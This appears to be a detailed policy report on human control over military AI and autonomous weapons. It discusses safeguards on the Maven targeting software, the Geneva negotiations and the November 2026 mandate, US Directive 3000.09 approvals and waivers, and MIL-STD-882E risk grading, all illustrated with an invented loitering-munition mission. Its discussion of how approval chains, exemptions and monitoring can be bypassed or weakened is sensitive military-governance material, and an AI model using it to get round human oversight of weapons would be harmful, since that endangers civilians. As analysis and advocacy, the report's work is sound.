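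After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody can tell how good it is without knowing how many it missed, and it could make matters worse if staff start to treat unflagged targets as verified. Requiring the human check for every target, flagged or not, would be safer.

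Requiring an approver to write down why the object is a military objective and what she checked slows her down and gives investigators a record to examine later. At one minute per target, this would add almost 17 hours to the review of 1,000 proposals, so a busy headquarters will be tempted to let software write the reasons. The record would then contain the software's output and no evidence of what the officer considered.

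Supervisors can also slip proposals with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Such tests would replace the invented 30 and 80 per cent with a measured catch rate. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, their true rate would probably lie between 72 and 88 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the system needs a block, invisible to the reviewers, that keeps planted targets from reaching a launch crew.

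A cap would limit proposals to the number the staff can examine. In the five and a half hours of the example, one reviewer could give 111 proposals three minutes each. About 11 of them would be wrong, and if she caught 80 per cent of those, she would still approve two. The army would also strike only about 100 correct targets instead of 900. Commanders will accept that reduction more readily for planned attacks on buildings than for rockets about to fire on their troops. A cap alone also does not ensure that reviewers use the extra time.

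An audit of refusals records how often reviewers reject proposed targets and what happens afterwards. If the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, good reviewers should refuse around 100 of 1,000 proposals. If they refuse only five, they have caught at most 5 per cent of the errors. A low number might instead mean that the software has improved, so an audit works best alongside planted errors. Auditors can also check whether refused targets were resubmitted through a colleague and whether officers who refused often lost their posts.

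Neither aircraft experiment tested any of these five safeguards. The independent source has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. The same research suggests that explanations alone can do harm, since simplistic or demanding ones may increase misplaced trust. The case for using recorded reasons, planted errors, caps and refusal audits in targeting rests mainly on reasoning like that above. Planted errors would be a sensible place to start, because an army could use them to test the other four safeguards.

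### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

All of these safeguards depend on an attack waiting for someone's approval, but future systems might not wait. A new chapter on the future in the US joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's report on NDTV. The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

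The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the reply describes present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the reply does not specify which decisions count as critical. The word "actions" is similarly vague. It could cover software that redirects a camera while an officer watches, which is of little concern, or software that begins a strike unless she objects, which would treat her silence as approval.

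In the earlier example, suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors but has time for only 600 of the 1,000 proposals. If every strike needs her approval, 12 wrong targets get through and the other 400 proposals wait. If strikes go ahead unless she stops them, those 400 also go ahead, including 40 against wrong targets. The total rises from 12 to 52, even though her reviews are just as accurate.

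In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, proposes that a system should have to pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, so that an enemy who deceived the model could not bypass the check. Low-stakes, reversible steps, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without a person. Oktenli reports no trials of the design. It would suit a strike on the warehouse, which could wait an hour, much better than defence against an incoming missile, where the crew could die waiting for authorisation.

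## What human-control requirements ask for

No treaty requires a pause like the one Oktenli proposes, and none specifies when a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon. States, campaigners and the ICRC have proposed several standards for human control. Most would have a person judge the attack and limit the weapon before launch. They differ on what that person must still be able to do after launch, and on whether the standard should become new law binding on states.

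The invented mission illustrates these differences. Its 12 loitering munitions spend 40 minutes searching a 10 km by 10 km box for radar vehicles, and the data link fails in the 25th minute.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners favour the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2025) said in a statement on the Geneva talks that it had long called for such control with Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded. Article 36, another campaign group, says in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that states must not permit any weapon lacking such control. On this view the standard applies to the weapon as well as its user, so a careful commander cannot make a weapon acceptable if its design leaves no room for control.

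Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) try to define human control by asking what it is for. They want it to support accountability and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Good training and design can improve the quality of an operator's involvement. They think it is more important to settle which powers over a weapon belong only to humans, above all in the last interaction between a person and the weapon before it applies force.

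While the link to a munition over the search box works, that last interaction is the operator's chance to stop its dive. Once the link has failed, it may be the launch, which could have been half an hour earlier. Miller would probably accept this, since his version of meaningful human control does not depend on live intervention. A campaigner whose version requires someone to be able to intervene during the attack would object, unless the munitions stop searching when the link drops.

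PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, treats human control as a matter of degree. Its text on autonomous weapons mentions "significant control", "effective control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement" as possible levels. The last is close to the American standard.

### The American standard

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" lets people make the required decisions before activation. The Pentagon's directive also requires that, during the operation, a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

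The 12 munitions could meet this standard even after the link fails, because they would still be searching inside the box, within the 40 minutes, for the type of target the commander chose. They might meet it without an operator at all. They are most likely to fall short on the commander's unstated intentions. A munition can track the 40-minute limit, but it cannot detect that refugees have entered an area she believed to be empty unless someone has built it to look for them.

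The word "appropriate" gives armed forces flexibility, and there is a serious argument for that. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Singapore's delegate describes an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Requiring live intervention everywhere would rule out such a defence. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so outsiders who think armed forces have left too little to human judgement have no agreed standard to hold them to.

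### What the ICRC would ban and limit

The ICRC wants states first to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, because they are the hardest to control. In its working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning systems designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature.

The two bans would probably not cover the munitions. Radar vehicles are military by nature, and the software aims at the vehicle, although its crew may die. If the commander told the same munitions to look for men carrying rifles, the ICRC would ban the mission outright, however small the box. A soldier can surrender or be wounded after launch, and a sensor may not recognise either. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that weapons of this kind could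 become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them.

The mission would have more trouble meeting the restrictions. The ICRC's position paper also calls for limits on duration, area and scale, for use only where civilians are absent, and for supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. The commander would have to redraw the box to exclude any clinic or village, and she would also need a plan for the link failure.

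These rules would prevent some lawful attacks. A bridge that carries military traffic can be a military objective because of its use, but an autonomous weapon could not attack it. Human-operated weapons still could, so how much the rules would restrict an army depends on how often it needs to attack such targets without a working communications link.

The ICRC is more flexible about control than its proposed bans suggest. Its delegate told the expert group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander who cannot steer a munition may therefore still control its effects by choosing the target, place and time.

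### The Geneva text, measure by measure

The expert group in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS) spent two and a half years on a draft that tried to join these views. A November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the group had softened this to a description of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed for compliance with the law, with a list of measures through which states "should" ensure it. The draft would still bar states from using a system if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires.

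**Chain of command.** A responsible chain of command and control must operate the weapon, and a human must assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of how the system identifies, selects and engages targets. For the 12 munitions, someone with authority has to order the launch after considering, for example, how often the software mistakes a mobile crane for a radar vehicle. This requirement does not by itself give anyone a way to stop an attack once the munitions are in flight.

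**Targets, time and area.** The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration and the geographical scope. The mission has all three limits, but the draft sets no maximum for any of them. A commander could choose 40 hours and a whole province if she could still anticipate the effects, though that would be much harder. Tighter limits make it easier. Halving each side of the box cuts the area from 100 to 25 square kilometres, and ending the search after 30 minutes cuts the time without a link from 15 minutes to five.

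**Number of engagements.** The December draft also listed a limit on how many engagements a system can carry out autonomously. Each munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the 12 munitions can already make no more than 12 attacks. If the commander wanted a real check, she could launch four and look at the results before deciding about the next four. Norway's delegate defended the limit for this reason, as a point at which the weapon needs new authorisation. The limit matters more for a system that can reload, because nothing in the hardware stops it after the first few mistakes.

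**Mission parameters.** The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A munition may fly around a hill, but it may not extend its mission by 20 minutes or start treating trucks with generators as radar vehicles. Israel proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful updates can happen within limits people have already set. Under that proposal, a munition could widen its search area without anyone having assessed the wider area beforehand, as long as the result was lawful.

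Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye made a related point, according to the UN transcript. It understood the measure not to rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised earlier. Navigation is easy to accept, but self-protection is harder because a weapon that fires back may strike a kind of target that the original mission did not include, so a person would have to authorise that response explicitly.

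Another measure in the draft covers deactivation and self-destruction.

Delegates disagreed about whether a state has to adopt all the measures. The ICRC called them a minimum and wanted all of them applied to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted the list to contain examples for use "where appropriate". The commander would need a time limit even over empty desert under the ICRC's reading, but could drop it under Israel's if the other limits were enough. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which helps explain why both sides could accept it.

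### What changed in September 2026

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gives 4 September as the date of adoption, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. They can both be right, because on the last evening the chair proposed "stopping the clock", which lets diplomats finish late without changing the official date. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is the authority for the exact wording, since the UN's transcripts of the talks are unofficial and made by speech-recognition software.

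Several changes are clear from the chair's own explanations and from Human Rights Watch's account.

| Point | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, in the chair's presentation of the adopted report |
| Law that use must respect | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the same presentation |
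| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | The rules must be taken into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions for keeping or acquiring them | Paragraph deleted from the draft of 3 September |

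Human Rights Watch says the change in the second row narrows the wording to IHL alone. The chair's phrase may be somewhat wider. Norway's delegate thought similar American wording would still cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict.

The adopted report also omits the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that the ICRC had defended. According to the chair, it instead requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander could meet this requirement with good test results for the munition, even if nobody could reconstruct why it selected a particular vehicle. The omission would hurt investigators more than commanders, because traceability would have helped investigators find a fault after an accident.

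By early September, the chair's proposals no longer included the number of engagements. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked for it to be restored. The chair did not mention restoring it when he explained his revised draft on 3 September.

In March, Belgium had warned delegations against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. After the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states responsible.

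### Whether "human" still covers "control"

The new phrase puts "human" directly before "judgement" and no longer before "control". Pakistan objected that readers might conclude a machine could control itself. Its delegate argued that control is as human as judgement, because people draw the search area, limit the time and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Portugal had made a similar point earlier that day. The British delegate replied to Portugal that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that legal compliance may need, and that the critical thing is to keep human judgement.

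The British and Pakistani views lead to nearly the same result for a geofence, a software boundary that a weapon may not cross, because a person draws the boundary even though software enforces it. The views differ over a program that determines on its own whether there is enough evidence for a munition to attack. Britain could count that program among the controls, provided a person had judged that using it would be lawful. Pakistan's view would also require that a person be able to constrain what the program does.

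The change in word order does not by itself make machine control sufficient. Greece accepted the new word order because the draft also included a sentence stating that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly. Human Rights Watch reads the adopted report as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan feared that a commander could meet this condition by making a determination in good faith, regardless of whether she could constrain the weapon afterwards. Israel, by contrast, objected that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and held that design choices and limits set beforehand can serve instead.

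Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as meaning that whenever the law requires someone to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, under which attackers have to reassess when circumstances change.

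The positions lead to different results when the refugees enter the search box in the 30th minute. Under the chair's proposal, the commander met her obligation at launch, because she had no reason to expect them. Under Ireland's, somebody must still be able to act on news of their arrival, so the army needs a more reliable link or munitions that stop when they lose it. Under Norway's, the result depends on whether the law requires a new judgement in the 30th minute. An army might argue that it does not, because the duty covers only feasible precautions and none is feasible once the link is lost. A duty to retain the capacity to intervene would rule out that argument, since the army chose a munition that keeps searching without a link.

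Singapore's air-defence case is still a good reason not to require live human intervention for every weapon. A missile defence system operates for seconds against objects that are rarely civilian, whereas the munitions search an inhabited area for most of an hour. A standard could require that people be able to intervene when the situation can change before the mission ends, and accept limits set beforehand in other cases. The chair later told states that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, but he did not read out the clause.

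### The states' positions on binding rules

Türkiye rejected any duty of constant direct control and said that the paragraphs containing "must" reflect only duties a state already has. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important part of complying with IHL, and that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. Under this position, it would be hard to check whether a state keeps human control. If outside investigators are right about the drone at Zaporizhzhia, its operators chose an area and let the software pick the target. A state free to define control could say that choosing the area was enough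 to meet its definition.

The American requests were more specific. According to other delegates' summaries in early September, the United States wanted personnel to weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time, and to give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed the reference to giving effect to judgement but distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act, since a commander can take great care and still be unable to stop anything.

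China welcomed the report and called for the next mandate to come from consensus within the Convention. Its 2022 proposal would ban a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and one feature of that class is that nobody can terminate the weapons once they have started. The 12 munitions would not obviously belong to it, since the operator can stop them during the first 25 minutes.

Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol to start immediately and warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland was less critical and called the draft of 3 September the minimum basis for moving forward.

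### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention, which met in Geneva from 16 November until the morning of 21 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, but the attempt failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

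The conference instead gave the experts two years to work out an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and participants settled on "develop". CNA gives the verb as "elaborate". Anews reported that the experts are to draft a text and advise states on whether to make it legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to an immediate negotiating mandate.

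The mandate therefore does not settle the central dispute, because the experts may still recommend a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. The list of weapons to ban is also undecided, since the president said the experts would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Any of the Convention's 128 parties can block the result, because they decide by consensus.

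Most states want more than that, though the counts measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, about 55 per cent of its members. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that in November around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The ICRC cited 163 states that backed an October resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly calling for states to negotiate an instrument.

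General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Resolution 80/57, adopted the year before, reaffirmed states' existing obligation not to use any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The votes matter more as a sign of what states could do elsewhere. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to consider a process outside the Convention. States took that route with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and quickly agreed on a strong ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the armies most likely to use them.

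### Nuclear launch

Major powers have been willing to name the use of nuclear weapons as a decision that must stay with people. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024. The next month, Congress put a related policy into section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025. Under that section, AI use should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

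This is stricter than the general standards for conventional weapons. The commander of the 12 munitions may approve a type of target, an area and a period, and leave it to the software whether an attack happens at all. The Lima statement would not allow a president to do the equivalent with a nuclear weapon. The difference is easy to justify because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and bring retaliation, and nuclear decisions are rare enough for a person to make each one.

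The Lima statement is political and has no means of verification. Section 1638 is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and a later Congress can change it. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the warning systems that inform it. A president who had ten minutes to decide and relied on a program's report of incoming missiles would satisfy the statement, even though she would have less time and less independent evidence than many of the analysts who check Maven's targets.

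## Who approves a weapon and who accepts the risk that remains

Before a commander can order a weapon's use, lawyers review the weapon, officials approve its development and later its fielding, and senior leaders set the rules of engagement. Someone must also accept the risk from the weapon's remaining faults. In the United States, that person is often an acquisition official who will never command the weapon.

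### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state studies the weapon and continues through development and purchase. Each state chooses its own reviewers and need not publish their findings.

Reviewers of the 12 loitering munitions would check whether a treaty bans them, whether they cause needless suffering, and whether a commander can direct them at military objectives and limit their effects. For an ordinary shell, the last question depends largely on accuracy. For munitions that choose among vehicles, the reviewers also need to know how often the software mistakes a mobile crane for a radar vehicle, and in what weather and terrain. Lawyers cannot learn this from a description of the weapon, so they depend on test results, which engineers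 may not have when the review starts. A later update may also change what the munition attacks, and Article 36 sets no threshold for when an altered weapon counts as new.

The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires a legal review whenever a service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A modification can therefore need a review even if nobody calls the result a new weapon.

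A favourable legal review shows only that a weapon has lawful uses. Reviewers may clear a munition for use in open desert, but a commander can still break the law by launching it over a town.

### Approval to develop and approval to field

Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all agree to development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

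Outside the largest programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already settled much of the weapon's basic design. Fielding means giving troops any weapon for operations, including a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling the weapon experimental. Tests, exercises and genuine experiments do not count as fielding.

Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They must verify that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits failures. The service must have planned realistic tests, and lawyers must have finished a preliminary review. For the munitions, the officials might see a list of target types and a plan to test the software by flying it over cranes and lorries.

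Before the weapon is fielded, they need evidence that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that operators have training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is useful, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

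The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It therefore does not require a faultless weapon, and it sets no numerical threshold for what is acceptable.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it, and a working group advises on request whether a review is necessary. The service therefore seems to decide first whether its own weapon needs a review. If it considers a retrained target recogniser routine, the three approving officials may never hear of the change, although the directive still requires the service to test it.

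### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review.

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against very fast or massed attacks and select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
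- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

Exempt weapons still go through legal review, testing and the ordinary acquisition process. The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so commanders need specific approval before using an exempt base-defence system to hunt targets. A drone with an autonomous mode is not exempt merely because its users prefer to pick the targets themselves.

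The 12 munitions need both approvals because, although they have a supervising operator and attack materiel, they search for targets instead of defending anything. A service might argue that destroying radars defends the uncrewed aircraft flying behind the munitions. That would be a broad reading of the third exemption, but the exemption sets no limit on distance and, unlike the one for bases and crewed platforms, does not require an urgent attack.

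In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality also appear outside the parts of the directive that the deputy may waive, so they should still apply. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

It is hard to tell how often officials have used these procedures. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The outlet suggested that either no programme had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Services may also have designed or classified their weapons to fit the exemptions. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous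 weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon after that revision. The Pentagon was little more open by June 2026, when DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2025 defence authorisation act requires annual reports to Congress on approvals and deployments, but outsiders still cannot check whether officials ever refuse approval.

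There are also doubts about the work the three officials rely on. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said its requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use, but finding risks is part of their job. Some projects were at an early stage and not all are weapons, so the survey does not show that an autonomous weapon has passed review without a monitoring plan.

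The GAO also found that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Under Directive 3000.09, the three officials must check AI-enabled weapons against that plan. The Pentagon's operational test office, which evaluates evidence for the weapons it oversees, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

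### Rules of engagement and the order to attack

Approval to field a weapon lets the military issue it to soldiers but does not permit anyone to fire it at a particular target. That permission comes partly from rules of engagement, which are orders that specify when, where and against whom forces may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law but never looser. A headquarters could, for example, forbid the use of the munitions within five kilometres of a town or allow only a general to decide to launch them. In the American system, commanders can usually tighten the rules they receive but need approval from a higher authority to relax them.

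The commander who then orders the mission knows things nobody could have known at the earlier stages, such as where the clinic is and which roads refugees are using. Her order must also fit the earlier decisions. Under the directive, combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. If the officials in Washington approved the munitions for open country, she cannot rely on that approval in a city.

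Each approval further limits her choice, but together they do not make the decision for her. Suppose everyone has signed, and she then learns from another unit that the software has started attacking cranes. The lawyers and officials did not know this, and she has to act on it.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026. It may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and any changes to the approval chain are unknown. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify the congressional defence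 committees of changes within 30 days, so lawmakers may learn of a new version before the public does.

NSPM-11 gives little guidance on what the update should contain. It calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not mention the three officials, the exemptions or the waiver. The Pentagon could satisfy the memorandum by widening the exemptions, or by keeping the reviews as they are and setting deadlines for them.

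*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, says the memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. That is a fair reading of the memo's general approach, but the sentence that keeps commanders accountable refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy. It does not establish who is accountable when a munition attacks a crane.

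CSIS notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews should keep the rules closer to the technology, but may complicate approvals that are years apart. The munitions could enter development under one version and reach the fielding review three versions later, with different exemptions in force.

Congress may settle some of this by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's review process into statute, Liang reports, and would require records of how systems select targets and a repository of failures and near misses. The House bill would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive. A statute would be much harder to change than the 2023 directive, which a deputy secretary signed and the Pentagon can revise itself. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that neither bill had become law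 by 17 November and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them to all the armed forces (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). An internal memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's planners were to confer with Congress by the end of December on "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy to organise and equip forces. According to the memorandum, the secretary can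 delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not legislate.

The president can create the command himself, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. Until then, a portfolio manager for unmanned systems has much of the influence. Hegseth created that post earlier in the year, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. The manager recommends where the forces should invest and is to prototype a faster way of buying, while the services keep most of the money and run most of the purchases.

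None of the announced plans gives the command a vote in the directive's approvals. Its role might resemble that of Special Operations Command, which has some powers of its own to buy equipment. The directive treats that command's commander like a service secretary, who develops and tests weapons and must submit them for senior review. With similar powers, the new command would submit its weapons for review, and the same three officials would still decide. Under the Senate bill, it would train forces and write doctrine but employ its systems in operations through other combatant commands, so one of those would usually give the order to launch.

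But the applicant prepares much of the evidence. The Senate version would also give the command authority over operational testing. The command, whose mission is to field autonomous systems quickly, would then test the systems it wants to field, which would make an independent test office more valuable.

### The United Kingdom and Sweden

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its Article 36 reviews. Its main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives the policy's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024. A related British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the American delegation rejected in Geneva.

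JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including decision-support systems such as Maven that fall outside Directive 3000.09. Under it, defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are responsible for how their whole organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles, whereas the American officials approve one weapon at a time. The British arrangement makes it easier to find someone to question about a targeting program, but the American one makes it clearer who allowed a particular weapon to enter service.

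Sweden publishes its legal review procedure in a 2007 government ordinance. The authorities that develop or buy a weapon must bring the project to a standing delegation, which can urge them to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict how forces use the weapon. The delegation does not run the project, so it has less reason than the buyer to want a favourable answer. But like other reviewers, it would have difficulty judging how a weapon responds to cranes if the buyer's tests included none.

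### How the American standard grades a risk

A weapon can pass all these reviews with known faults. Directive 3000.09 refers to Military Standard 882E (MIL-STD-882E) for system safety. The Pentagon issued this edition in 2012 and amended it in 2023. Under the standard, engineers identify hazards, grade each by severity and probability, reduce the risk where they can, and ask an official to accept the risk that remains.

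Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, permanently and totally disable someone, or cause at least $10 million in losses. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cost someone at least a day's work, and negligible ones do less than that. Probability has five levels, for which the standard offers illustrative numbers over the life of one item:

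- frequent, at least 1 in 10
- probable, from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10
- occasional, from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100
- remote, from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000
- improbable, below 1 in a million

The matrix combines the two grades.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
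| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who may accept it. The component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a whole service, may accept a high risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes and is often a general or an admiral, may accept a serious one. The programme manager may accept medium and low risks. The Pentagon is reorganising these posts, and National Law Review reports that the Army is to have a single acquisition executive for autonomy, who may take over some of these decisions.

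### One hazard of the loitering munitions

Suppose a munition mistakes a mobile crane for a radar vehicle and kills the driver. The death makes the mishap catastrophic. Suppose also that one munition in 100 passes a crane during its flight and that the software mistakes one crane in 20 for a radar vehicle. The chance that any one munition attacks a crane is then 1 in 2,000, which is also its lifetime probability because each munition flies only once. That probability falls in the remote band. The matrix classifies a catastrophic mishap with a remote probability as a serious risk, so the program executive officer decides whether to accept it.

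The programme's safety staff could also have treated the launch of all 12 as one event. The chance that at least one of them attacks a crane is then roughly 1 in 200. That makes the hazard occasional and the risk high, so the decision moves up to the head of acquisition for the whole service, even though the weapon and the danger are the same in both calculations. An official who reviews such a grade therefore needs to check what the engineers counted as one item.

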